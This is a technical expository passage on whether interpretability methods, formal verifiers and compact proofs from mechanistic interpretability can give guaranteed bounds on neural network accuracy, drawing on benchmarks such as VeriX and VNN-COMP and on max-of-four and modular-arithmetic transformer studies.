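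More recent work also includes faults that nobody planted. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde et al. (2025) used interpretability methods on four medical datasets, some with artificial artefacts and some with real ones. They report finding and reducing the resulting biases in three kinds of network, including modern vision transformers. This is good evidence that such methods can work on current models, but it doesn't show how often they detect artefacts that no researcher would recognise as such.

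### The people who read explanations

Even if an explanation contains evidence of a fault, someone has to notice it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists a dataset with common problems and either SHAP or a readable model that displays the effect of each input. They observed 11 people at work and surveyed another 197. Few could correctly describe what the tools' charts meant, and many trusted the tools too much. Some took the existence of a chart as a sign that the model was sound.

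In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues also showed people a classifier's predictions with heatmaps and asked them to judge whether the classifier was fit for use. The participants mostly went by whether the predictions were right, and could not identify the faulty classifiers from the heatmaps. This is a serious problem for finding shortcuts, because a model that uses a shortcut gives correct answers on ordinary test images.

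An engineer therefore needs to know the detection rate for the method and its readers together. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who are experts in heatmaps, missed the aeroplane padding. A busy hospital employee who looks at 20 heatmaps before approving a model would probably miss more.

### Searching for the errors directly

An engineer with labelled test data can also start from the model's errors. Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar inputs on which the model does unusually badly. Domino, which Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, represents each input's content as a list of numbers, then looks for clusters of inputs with similar content and similar errors. It also proposes a description of each cluster in words. In 1,235 test settings with known weak groups, Domino accurately identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

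That is a low rate, but slice discovery has a practical advantage over heatmaps because it gives an error count for each group, so the engineer can see at once how much the group matters. She should check that count on fresh data, because a search through many possible groups will turn up some that look bad by chance.

Slice discovery works only if the test data contain inputs on which the shortcut fails. It might have found the COVID-19 classifier's false alarms in the online collection, but it could not have found D2Neighbors' problem with smoother resizing, because the test data contained no images resized that way. The explanation revealed that problem, so the two approaches can complement each other.

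A third option is to search the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with classifiers that each detect one possible shortcut, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists had put together, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Because each classifier detects only one kind of shortcut, a classifier for sharpness won't detect others, such as a chest tube.

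### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 20% of models of some kind have a shortcut, and that an explanation method detects 60% of these but raises a false alarm for 10% of the models without one. Of 1,000 models, 200 have a shortcut, and the method misses 80 of them. It also correctly finds no shortcut in 720 of the other 800. The method therefore finds no shortcut in 80 + 720 = 800 models, of which 80 have one. If an engineer applies the method to one of these models and finds no shortcut, there is still a 10% chance that the model has one.

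In general, if π is the share of models with a shortcut, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

P(shortcut, given a clean report) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The table shows how the answer varies with the detection rate and the share of models that have a shortcut, for a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Detection rate | 5% have a shortcut | 20% have a shortcut | 50% have a shortcut |
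|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 10% | 31% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 16% | 44% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

In the last row, the method flags faulty and sound models equally often, so a clean report doesn't help the engineer judge whether a model is sound. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that heatmaps may be almost as uninformative for an unfamiliar signal such as blur.

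The share of models with a shortcut is also uncertain and could be high. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), every model tested relied on the wrong features in at least some cases. If every model of a certain type has some shortcut, a report that shows none means that the method missed it.

Even the 10% in the first calculation is too high for most performance bounds. Suppose the engineer has tested her model on data from the training hospitals and calculated a 95% upper bound on its error rate. She wants to apply the bound at a new hospital, arguing that the explanation revealed no shortcut that could fail there. If she accepts a 5% risk of being wrong, the remaining 10% chance of a shortcut is already twice that, before allowing for sampling error. She also doesn't know how much a shortcut would raise the error rate.

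To reduce the chance of a shortcut from 20% to 1%, she would need a detection rate of about 96.4%. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, the method would have to find every one of 81 planted faults. Casper and colleagues' benchmark has 12 trojans. A method that found all 12 would have shown a detection rate of at least 78%, which would leave a nearly 6% chance of a shortcut.

These calculations treat the planted faults as a random sample of the faults in real models. Nobody can draw such a sample, because researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. Source tags and blurred backgrounds are in the benchmarks because someone imagined them or had already found something similar. The engineer worries most about faults nobody has anticipated. The detection rate for those is unknown, and could be 60% or close to zero.

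A second explanation method helps only if it detects faults the first one misses. If two methods each detect 60% of shortcuts and their misses are independent, two clean reports reduce the chance of a shortcut from 20% to about 5%. If both are heatmap methods that can't show blur, the second report may add almost nothing. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) concludes that explanations are valuable in a safety argument but can't assure safety by themselves.

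A clean report is more useful when the possible faults are few and familiar. A factory that uses the same kind of camera and model on many production lines could plant faults it has seen before, measure how many its inspectors find, and keep that figure up to date. If the engineer can name a single shortcut, she doesn't need a detection rate for it, because she can edit it out and count the errors, as with the pedestrian's shadow.

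## Can an explanation carry a guarantee of its own?

Some explanations come with a condition under which the prediction stays the same, backed by statistical evidence or a proof. An engineer might be able to use these conditions to bound a model's performance, but she has to know exactly what each one guarantees.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced anchors in 2018 to fix a weakness of LIME, their earlier method. A LIME surrogate doesn't show how far from the original input it still applies. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "X2 = 1 and X3 = 1". Its precision is the chance that the model makes the same prediction on an altered input z that also satisfies the rule:

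precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule).

The user chooses a minimum precision, such as 95%, and a confidence level. The algorithm adds conditions to the rule one at a time and runs the model on randomly altered inputs until the results show, at the chosen confidence level, that the rule meets the minimum precision. Among the rules that qualify, it gives priority to the one that applies to the most inputs.

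Suppose a classifier has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes when X1 + 2·X2·X3 exceeds 1.5. At (1, 1, 1) the score is 3, so the answer is yes. If the alterations set each free input to 0 or 1 with equal probability, the rule "X2 = 1" has a precision of 50%, because the answer is then yes exactly when X3 = 1. If they instead set X3 to 1 in 96% of cases, the same rule has a precision of 96% and qualifies as an anchor. The engineer can therefore rely on the stated precision only if the altered inputs resemble those the model will receive in operation.

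If they do, she can treat the anchor as a surrogate with a single rule and add the rule's error to its disagreement with the detector, as before. Suppose at least 98% of the images that satisfy the rule contain a pedestrian, and the detector reports a pedestrian in at least 95% of them. The detector is then wrong on at most 2% + 5% = 7% of those images.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) tested anchors for 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs by keeping the pixels in each anchor and overlaying them on other images. After ten such changes, 85% of the digit anchors and 72% of the sign anchors had preserved the prediction every time. After 1,000 changes, 37% and 15% had. An engineer therefore shouldn't read an anchor as a rule without exceptions. The anchors may still have met their guarantee, because an anchor with a precision of exactly 95% would preserve the prediction through ten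 independent changes about 60% of the time, and through 100 changes less than 1% of the time.

### Sets of inputs that fix the prediction

Marques-Silva defines an abductive explanation as a set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any input from the set would break the guarantee.

At (1, 1, 1), the set {X2, X3} is an abductive explanation. With both fixed at 1, the score is 2 or 3, and both exceed 1.5. If either feature were free, it could be 0, which would lower the score to 1. X1 never affects the decision, because the score is at most 1 when X2·X3 is 0 and at least 2 when it is 1.

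Yet with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the Shapley value gives X1 the same share of the score as X2 and X3. Both results are correct, since the score depends on X1 even though the decision doesn't. Applying the Shapley formula to the decision instead, with yes as 1 and no as 0, gives 0 to X1 and 1/2 each to X2 and X3.

A decision can have more than one abductive explanation. If the threshold were 0.5, either {X1} or {X2, X3} would be enough for a yes. An engineer who saw only the second set might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores X1.

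Abductive explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are cases that someone has altered slightly to change a model's prediction. Any alteration that changes the prediction must change at least one input in every sufficient set, or the set would not be sufficient. With the threshold at 0.5, for example, an attacker must change X1 and either X2 or X3. An algorithm can use this in reverse by collecting alterations that change the prediction, then looking for the smallest set of inputs that includes at least one changed input from each.

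### How a verifier proves the claim

The example has only eight possible inputs, but an image has too many versions to check one at a time. A verifier checks them together by calculating limits on what each part of the network can output.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When X2 and X3 are 0 or 1, their product equals ReLU(X2 + X3 − 1), so the example is a small network with the output

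X1 + 2·ReLU(X2 + X3 − 1).

To check {X2, X3}, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets X1 range from 0 to 1. The ReLU then outputs exactly 1 and the score lies between 2 and 3, which completes the proof.

In larger networks these limits quickly become too loose. Suppose part of a network calculates a pedestrian's distance from the centre of the lane as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x lies between −1 and 1 metre. The engineer wants to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits gives 2, and the proof fails. But at least one term is always zero, so a verifier that treats positive and negative x as separate cases can prove that the sum is at most 1.

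It can also get this result without splitting, by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. The lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which always add up to 1. The best current tools propagate linear limits like these through the network and split cases where the limits are still too loose.

Splitting can take a lot of computation, because 30 units that could each be on or off give more than a billion cases. Wu and colleagues note that checking a property of a network made of linear pieces is NP-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient set is probably harder still, since Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that for networks with several layers this problem is complete for a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Marques-Silva cautions against reading too much into worst-case results, since solvers for other NP-hard problems often work well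 in practice.

### Verified explanations for text and images

*On the Role of Explainability and Uncertainty in Ensuring Safety of AI* (Falconmore, 2022) describes optimal robust explanations for text classifiers. Such an explanation is a set of words in the input that, if kept fixed, guarantees the prediction while the other words change. Each of the other words may change only to words with similar numerical representations, such as its 25 nearest neighbours, rather than to any word. The method finds the set that gives this guarantee and minimises a chosen measure, the simplest being the number of words.

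Falconmore's networks took inputs of 25 to 100 words, and one that classified film reviews from 100 words was 81% accurate. The search reached its two-hour time limit for some sizes of allowed change. The method can also make an anchor robust by adding the fewest words needed.

An engineer can check for bias by searching for such an explanation that leaves out a particular word, like an actor's name. If none exists, changing that word alone can change the prediction.

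VeriX, developed by Wu and colleagues, does something similar for images. The user chooses how much each pixel may change, and the algorithm goes through the pixels from the least to the most influential. For each one, a verifier checks whether the prediction stays the same when that pixel and all those already set aside change by up to the allowed amount. If the verifier proves this, the algorithm sets the pixel aside as irrelevant. Otherwise the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and the verifier usually also produces an altered image that changes the prediction. If a check is inconclusive, the explanation may be larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

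The table gives averages for changes of up to 5% on handwritten digits and 0.5% on traffic signs.

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| VeriX, pixels in random order | 294 | 157 | 384 | 814 |
| VeriX, verifier that doesn't split cases | 331 | 106 | 385 | 858 |
| Anchors, without a proof | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |

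Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on neural networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units, which told two digits apart. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, and reports smaller explanations and shorter run times.

The explanation also shrinks as the allowed change gets smaller. For one image of a zero, no pixel mattered when each could change by only 1%, so the explanation was empty. An empty explanation is the best possible result for setting a limit, because the guarantee then covers every change of up to 1% per pixel across the whole image.

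### Stability certificates

A stability certificate concerns whether the prediction changes when someone reveals more of the input than the explanation selected, as it did when the turtle photograph was reclassified as a coral reef. Jin and colleagues call an explanation hard stable if revealing up to a given number of extra parts never changes the prediction. They also define a stability rate, the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged.

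Their algorithm estimates this rate by trying random additions, and it works with any model. With 738 trials, the estimate is within five percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. If none of 299 trials changes the prediction, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the possible additions would change it. The calculation is the same as for failure-free tests.

Jin and colleagues describe the second result as certifying hard stability, but it is weaker than a proof. Suppose 60 parts of an image are hidden and the user may reveal up to three. There are 36,051 possible additions, and 1% of them is about 360. The engineer could run the model on all 36,051, but if the user could reveal up to ten parts, there would be more than 75 billion.

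An older approach gets a certificate without checking the additions one by one. It averages the model's predictions over many copies of the input, each with random parts hidden, which gives the averaged model a known Lipschitz constant. The certificate covers only the averaged model, which is usually less accurate than the original.

Jin and colleagues found that mild averaging can improve stability with little loss of accuracy. If each part stays visible with probability λ, the gap between their lower limit on the stability rate and 100% is multiplied by λ. For example, λ = 0.75 would raise a limit of 80% to 85%. At λ = 0 the model receives the same input for every image, so its explanations are perfectly stable but its predictions are useless.

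These certificates concern images with parts hidden, which a car's camera doesn't normally produce. They help an engineer decide whether to trust an explanation, but they don't set an upper limit on how often the detector fails on the road.

### The scale of current verifiers

The size of network an engineer can verify depends on the tools, which researchers compare every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. In each task, a tool had a limited time to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182.

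That percentage makes the results look better than they are, because nearly a third of the tasks involved text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The table shows how the best tool did on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
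| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 89% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The two photograph benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could verify, so those percentages would be higher for ordinary images. Even so, the number of inputs that can vary seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

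The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, appeared in only a few benchmarks. The benchmark devoted to them used networks with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Some of the image generators also used transformers, but only five of their inputs could vary.

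One benchmark is more like the pedestrian detector's task. It tests whether at least one box still identifies the same object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the image. Its images are 52 by 52 pixels, while SMIRK's have more than 130 times as many pixels.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. For most tasks nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, had no recorded errors, but that doesn't prove it is sound. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that can be checked independently.

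Rounding causes another gap. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer in the car rounds at every step, and different software may round differently. The network in the car might therefore behave differently from the one in the proof when an input is very close to a decision boundary.

### From a constant prediction to a correct one

All of these methods guarantee that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct. If the right answer in the three-input example is yes only when all three inputs are 1, the classifier is wrong at (0, 1, 1), but {X2, X3} is still a valid abductive explanation of its answer. VeriX also produces explanations whether or not the prediction is right.

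To turn the guarantee into one about accuracy near a given input, the engineer must also know that the true label is the same throughout the region. That is a reasonable assumption if each pixel in a photograph of a pedestrian changes by at most 1%. But if a verifier proves that the detector reports an empty road whatever appears in the left third of the image, the proof reveals a blind spot, because a pedestrian could be standing there.

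Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway. In one image the true distance was 1.75 metres and the estimate was 1.55, an error of 0.20 metres. If a verifier proved that the allowed changes to the image move the estimate by at most 0.10 metres, the error would be at most about 0.30 metres, as long as the aircraft's true position did not change.

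They suggest that their guarantee for changes of up to 5% covers modest differences in brightness caused by the weather. But the proof holds the pixels in the explanation fixed, and a change in the weather would change those too. A guarantee against such changes would need an empty explanation, so that no pixels were held fixed.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image would alter the network's answer. One network in the competition report classified 83.54% of 10,000 small photographs correctly. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, or about 0.8%, its certified accuracy was 66.04%.

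If the test images are a random sample, the binomial formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 35% on the share of new images from the same source that the network would get wrong under the worst allowed change. This performance bound combines proofs about individual images with statistics across images. It is much higher than the ordinary error rate of 16.46%, partly because an image counts as an error whenever the verifier runs out of time. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network trained for that range had an accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

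### How much of the domain the proofs cover

Certified accuracy requires a proof for each test image. An engineer could instead build a fixed collection of verified regions and check whether new inputs fall inside them. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that groups training examples with the same label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. They suggest using the regions as runtime guards, so that the system can assign lower confidence to predictions for inputs outside them.

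If the network gives the intended label throughout each region, then

P(network wrong) ≤ P(input outside every region) + P(input inside a region, but its true label differs).

The engineer can estimate the first term without labels. If 40 out of 1,000 random operating inputs fall outside the regions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the proportion of inputs outside them is about 5.2%. She still needs labels or a separate argument for the second term, because the grouping shows only that the training examples in a region have the same label.

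In the three-input example, fixing X2 and X3 at 1 guarantees a yes, and fixing either one at 0 guarantees a no. Every possible input meets at least one of these conditions, so together these explanations describe the classifier completely.

Regions around images cover far less, because a new image has to be close to an old one in every pixel. Even if an image had only 784 pixels, each with an independent 99% chance of being close enough, about one new image in 2,600 would fall inside the region.

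## Can understanding a network's inner workings prove how accurate it is?

To prove a bound for a whole operating domain, an engineer needs to cover more than small regions around individual images. Knowing which algorithm the network carries out might let her cover very different inputs together.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that algorithm from the network's weights. Researchers look for features, patterns in the network's internal values that correspond to something recognisable, and for circuits, the connections that calculate some features from others. To check an explanation, they usually alter part of the network and see whether the output changes as they expect. Removing the part, for example by setting its output to zero, is called ablation.

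Such checks can seem to support a wrong explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) describe two research groups that published different algorithms for the same kind of small network on the same task. Wu and colleagues then applied one group's checks to a network they knew did not fit that group's explanation, and the results still seemed to support it.

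In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test of understanding. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove how accurate it is with far less work than running it on every input. Such a compact proof would also give engineers a guaranteed bound on the network's performance.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

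Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and measure each network's true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

Each network is a transformer with one layer and 8,320 weights. Most transformers combine attention, which moves information between positions in the input, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons. These networks have only attention. They give each of the four numbers a score s_i and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1:

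w_i = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3) + exp(s_4)].

Each number t_i also has a list c(t_i) of 64 values, one for each possible answer. The network averages the four lists using the weights, then adds another list, d(t_4), which depends only on the last number:

output = w_1·c(t_1) + w_2·c(t_2) + w_3·c(t_3) + w_4·c(t_4) + d(t_4).

The network's answer is the number with the highest output value. In an example from the slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, the input is 40, 62, 3, 0, and the output values are 32.6 for 62, 16.8 for 61 and 0.6 for 63.

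Gross and colleagues examined the scores and the lists separately. The scores hardly depended on a number's position or on the last number, but they rose steadily with the number's size. On average, adding 1 to a number raised its score by 1.236, which multiplies its weight relative to the others by e^1.236, or about 3.4. In the list c(t), the highest value was almost always the one for t itself. The exceptions were the numbers from 0 to about 6, and only about one input in 7,000 has all four numbers that small. The values in d(t_4) were small.

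The network therefore attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. This works less well when the numbers are close together. For the input 61, 61, 61, 62, the 62 gets a weight of about 53% based on the average figures, and the three 61s share the other 47%. The margin is so narrow that small effects the explanation leaves out could change the network's answer.

### From an explanation to a theorem

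All the theorems that Gross and colleagues prove have the form

E[f(correct answer, network's answer)] ≥ b.

Here f is the score for one input, E is the average over a stated mix of inputs, and b is the bound. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and all inputs are equally likely, the theorem is that the network's accuracy is at least b.

The proof consists of a computation that takes the network's weights and outputs b, and a general argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, for any weights a network of this design could have. The researchers write the argument once, by hand, and then run the computation on each trained network. Their explanation of how the network works only helps them choose an efficient computation, so a mistaken explanation can't make the theorem false.

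The computation still has to allow for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues do this by pessimal ablation, which sets each unexplained part to whichever of its possible values most reduces the right answer's lead. If the right answer still scores highest, it will do so whatever values those parts take. For example, if the explained parts put the right answer 3 points ahead of its nearest rival and the unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 2, the proof counts the network's answer as correct. But if they could reduce it by 4, the proof counts the answer as an error, even if the network gets it right.

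The same template would work for other tasks only if someone can write down both the mix of inputs and the right answer for each. For a pedestrian detector, an engineer would have to use a set of labelled images instead. The theorem would then apply only to those images, and she could find the exact accuracy on them by running the network.

### Shorter proofs and lower bounds

The simplest proof runs the network on every input and needs no explanation of how the network works. A shorter proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. Suppose the input is 40, 12, 62, 3, so the largest number is 62 and the last is 3. Suppose also that the network is right for every arrangement that contains 62, ends in 3 and otherwise uses only 40s, and for every such arrangement that uses only 12s instead. Then it must also be right when 40 and 12 appear together. The proof therefore has to consider only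 three different numbers at a time, for a total of at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations. It is called cubic because this total grows with the cube of the range of numbers.

To shorten the proof further, the researchers had to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They used the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, and they set limits on some parts of the calculation separately, looking at only two numbers at a time. The table gives average results for the 151 networks.

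| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The refinement in the last row addresses a problem that arises when a proof takes the worst case of two parts separately. Suppose the right answer's lead is A + B, where A and B both depend on the last number. For one last number, A is 5 and B is between −4.5 and −3.5. For another, A is −5 and B is between 5.5 and 6.5. Adding the worst value of A (−5) to the worst value of B (−4.5) gives a lead of −9.5, although these two values never occur together.

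The researchers instead calculate the average of B for each last number, which is −4 in the first case and 6 in the second, and add it to A. The lead is then 1 in both cases. The rest of B can lower this lead by at most 0.5, so it is always at least 0.5 and the network always answers correctly. This takes hardly any extra computation, but it doubled the accuracy the researchers could prove for the real networks.

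The bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted the network. Attention scores rise steadily with a number's size, and in the table of scores this pattern is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Some of the sub-cubic proofs treat the rise as the only pattern and allow for the rest as error. Among proofs of equal length, these tended to give higher bounds for networks in which the rise was more dominant.

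For a task this small, an engineer would do better with random tests. If a network made 8 errors on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, the binomial formula would give 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least about 99.86%. The cubic proof removes the 5% risk that the bound is wrong, but it proves an accuracy of only 95.3%. As inputs get longer, the proof's work grows much more slowly than the work of running every input. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs, but the cubic proof would need only about six times as many operations.

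A compact proof also depends on the mix of inputs, as a statistical bound does. The 95.3% bound applies when all inputs are equally likely. If the network received only inputs from the remaining 4.7%, the proof would guarantee nothing about its accuracy. Gross and colleagues can calculate a bound for a different mix, but someone has to specify that mix first.

### How small errors become empty bounds

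A lower bound of 0% on accuracy is true of any network, so it is useless. Proofs often give bounds like this even when the explanation is nearly right, because small unexplained errors can add up to a large possible error.

Attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. When Gross and colleagues simplified the product to a single pattern, the error was small. Simplifying each table before multiplying forced them to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

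A network with many layers makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit grows. If ε_l is the largest possible error after layer l, then

ε_l ≤ K·ε_(l−1) + e_l,

where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant and e_l is the new error that the explanation introduces at that layer. Suppose K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers the limit is 0.01 · (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, which is a thousand times the error from one layer. If the right answer leads by 5 points, the proof can't rule out that the network gets it wrong.

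In a real network the errors may largely cancel, but someone can use this in a proof only if they can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could understand. If so, studying the network more closely might not solve the problem, because the errors may have no structure to find.

### Permutations and clock arithmetic

Two later studies applied the method to networks that include ordinary neurons. In one, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, to combine two reorderings of five objects. Given two reorderings, the network has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

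Their proof builds an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. Because the explanation is symmetric, one run of this network shows how large the right answer's lead is for every pair. The proof then limits how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The idealised network is a kind of surrogate, but its disagreement with the real network has a proven limit for every input.

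The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and 0% for about half. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network, by Stander and colleagues, gave a bound of 0% for all 100 networks.

The networks had an average accuracy of 100% when run on every pair, so a bound of 0% reflects a gap in the explanation rather than a fault in the network. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not match the explanation. Among the 55% of networks that appeared to match it, the average bound was 91.7%. The method is therefore a good test of explanations, but an engineer who got a bound of 0% would not know from the bound alone whether her network was unsafe or she had misunderstood it.

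She could also change the network to fit the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists a forthcoming paper by Jaburi and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations, as a step towards larger compact proofs. The bound would cover only the fine-tuned network, so she would have to deploy that one instead of the original.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and start again from 0 when they reach 59, as a clock does at 12. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into and comes out of the network's 512 neurons, but had not explained how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the exact area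 is proportional to

cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. This is highest when c is the correct sum.

The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so its height can't differ from a rectangle's by more than twice the distance from the point where they meet. This limits the total error without running all the inputs. The proven limits ranged from 48% to 70% of the average size of the exact area, depending on the frequency, while the real errors were between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues consider any limit below 100% meaningful because it shows that the explanation captures some of what the neurons do. But the limit applies to the neurons' output, not to the network's accuracy, which they knew was 100% from running every input.

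### Attempts on language models

In each of these studies, people had to work out a proof by hand for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a learned dictionary of features that reconstructs the internal values of many layers from a single list of feature values. The network's error is at most the distance from its final internal values to the reconstruction plus the distance from the reconstruction to the correct answer. The formula for ε_l limits the first distance, and the second is easy to calculate. Once written, the procedure works for any network with a crosscoder.

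The researchers tried it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything, partly because the proof treats each neuron as if a single feature determined its value. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total strength of the features acting on a neuron. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 80% but also increased its reconstruction error by about 20%. The researchers did obtain meaningful bounds within individual MLP layers.

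This story model is the largest network in these studies for which a compact proof gave a useful bound, and that bound covers one layer at a time. The useful bounds on accuracy are all for networks with a single layer of attention or neurons, on tasks where the researchers could check every input. Verifiers can handle larger networks, but only for small regions around given inputs.

Some researchers now use verifiers to check explanations in such regions. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives algorithms that find circuits in image networks and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network throughout a region. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) did something similar for replacement networks, which stand in for parts of a language model so that people can read off features.

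Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the replacement's output could differ from the original's when someone swaps words in a sentence for synonyms. For the language model GPT-2, the limits were looser in later layers. Retraining one replacement with the verifier in mind reduced its limit by about 90%. They had to check each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. The limits bound how unfaithful an explanation can be near a particular sentence, but not how often the model is wrong.

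### Assuming that errors are unrelated

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could use an estimate of the typical case instead of the worst case. They point to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022). The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross's project, works on this approach, known as heuristic arguments. The basic rule is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone shows a connection between them.

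Take the function Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3 again, with each input uniform between −1 and 1. The first estimate treats the inputs as independent, so the average of X2·X3 is the product of their averages, and the estimated average of Y is 0. If someone then shows that X2 and X3 are always equal, the average of their product is 1/3, and the estimate rises to 2/3.

This rule gives a very different answer when many small errors add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 unexplained parts each add or subtract 0.1. In the worst case they subtract 10 points, so a proof fails. If each part is equally likely to add or subtract, independently of the others, at least 75 of the 100 must subtract to remove the lead. The chance of this is about 3 in 10 million. If an engineer could rely on that figure, it would be much more useful than a bound that guarantees nothing.

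But the unexplained parts may not be independent. Suppose that for one input in 1,000, such as a scene in heavy fog, all 100 parts subtract at once. The network then fails on at least one input in 1,000, more than 3,000 times the estimated rate. No calculation based on independence would reveal this unless somebody had already noticed the connection.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Such estimates are most attractive for failures too rare to count. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) is about a language model that always outputs its top choice for the next token (a word or word fragment). The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token over a given mix of input texts.

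Random sampling works well if the token appears more than about once in n samples. If it is much rarer, the count is almost always zero. A million random texts without the token give a 95% upper bound on its rate of about three in a million, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. A model that handles a billion requests a day would produce the token about once every ten days at the first rate and practically never at the second.

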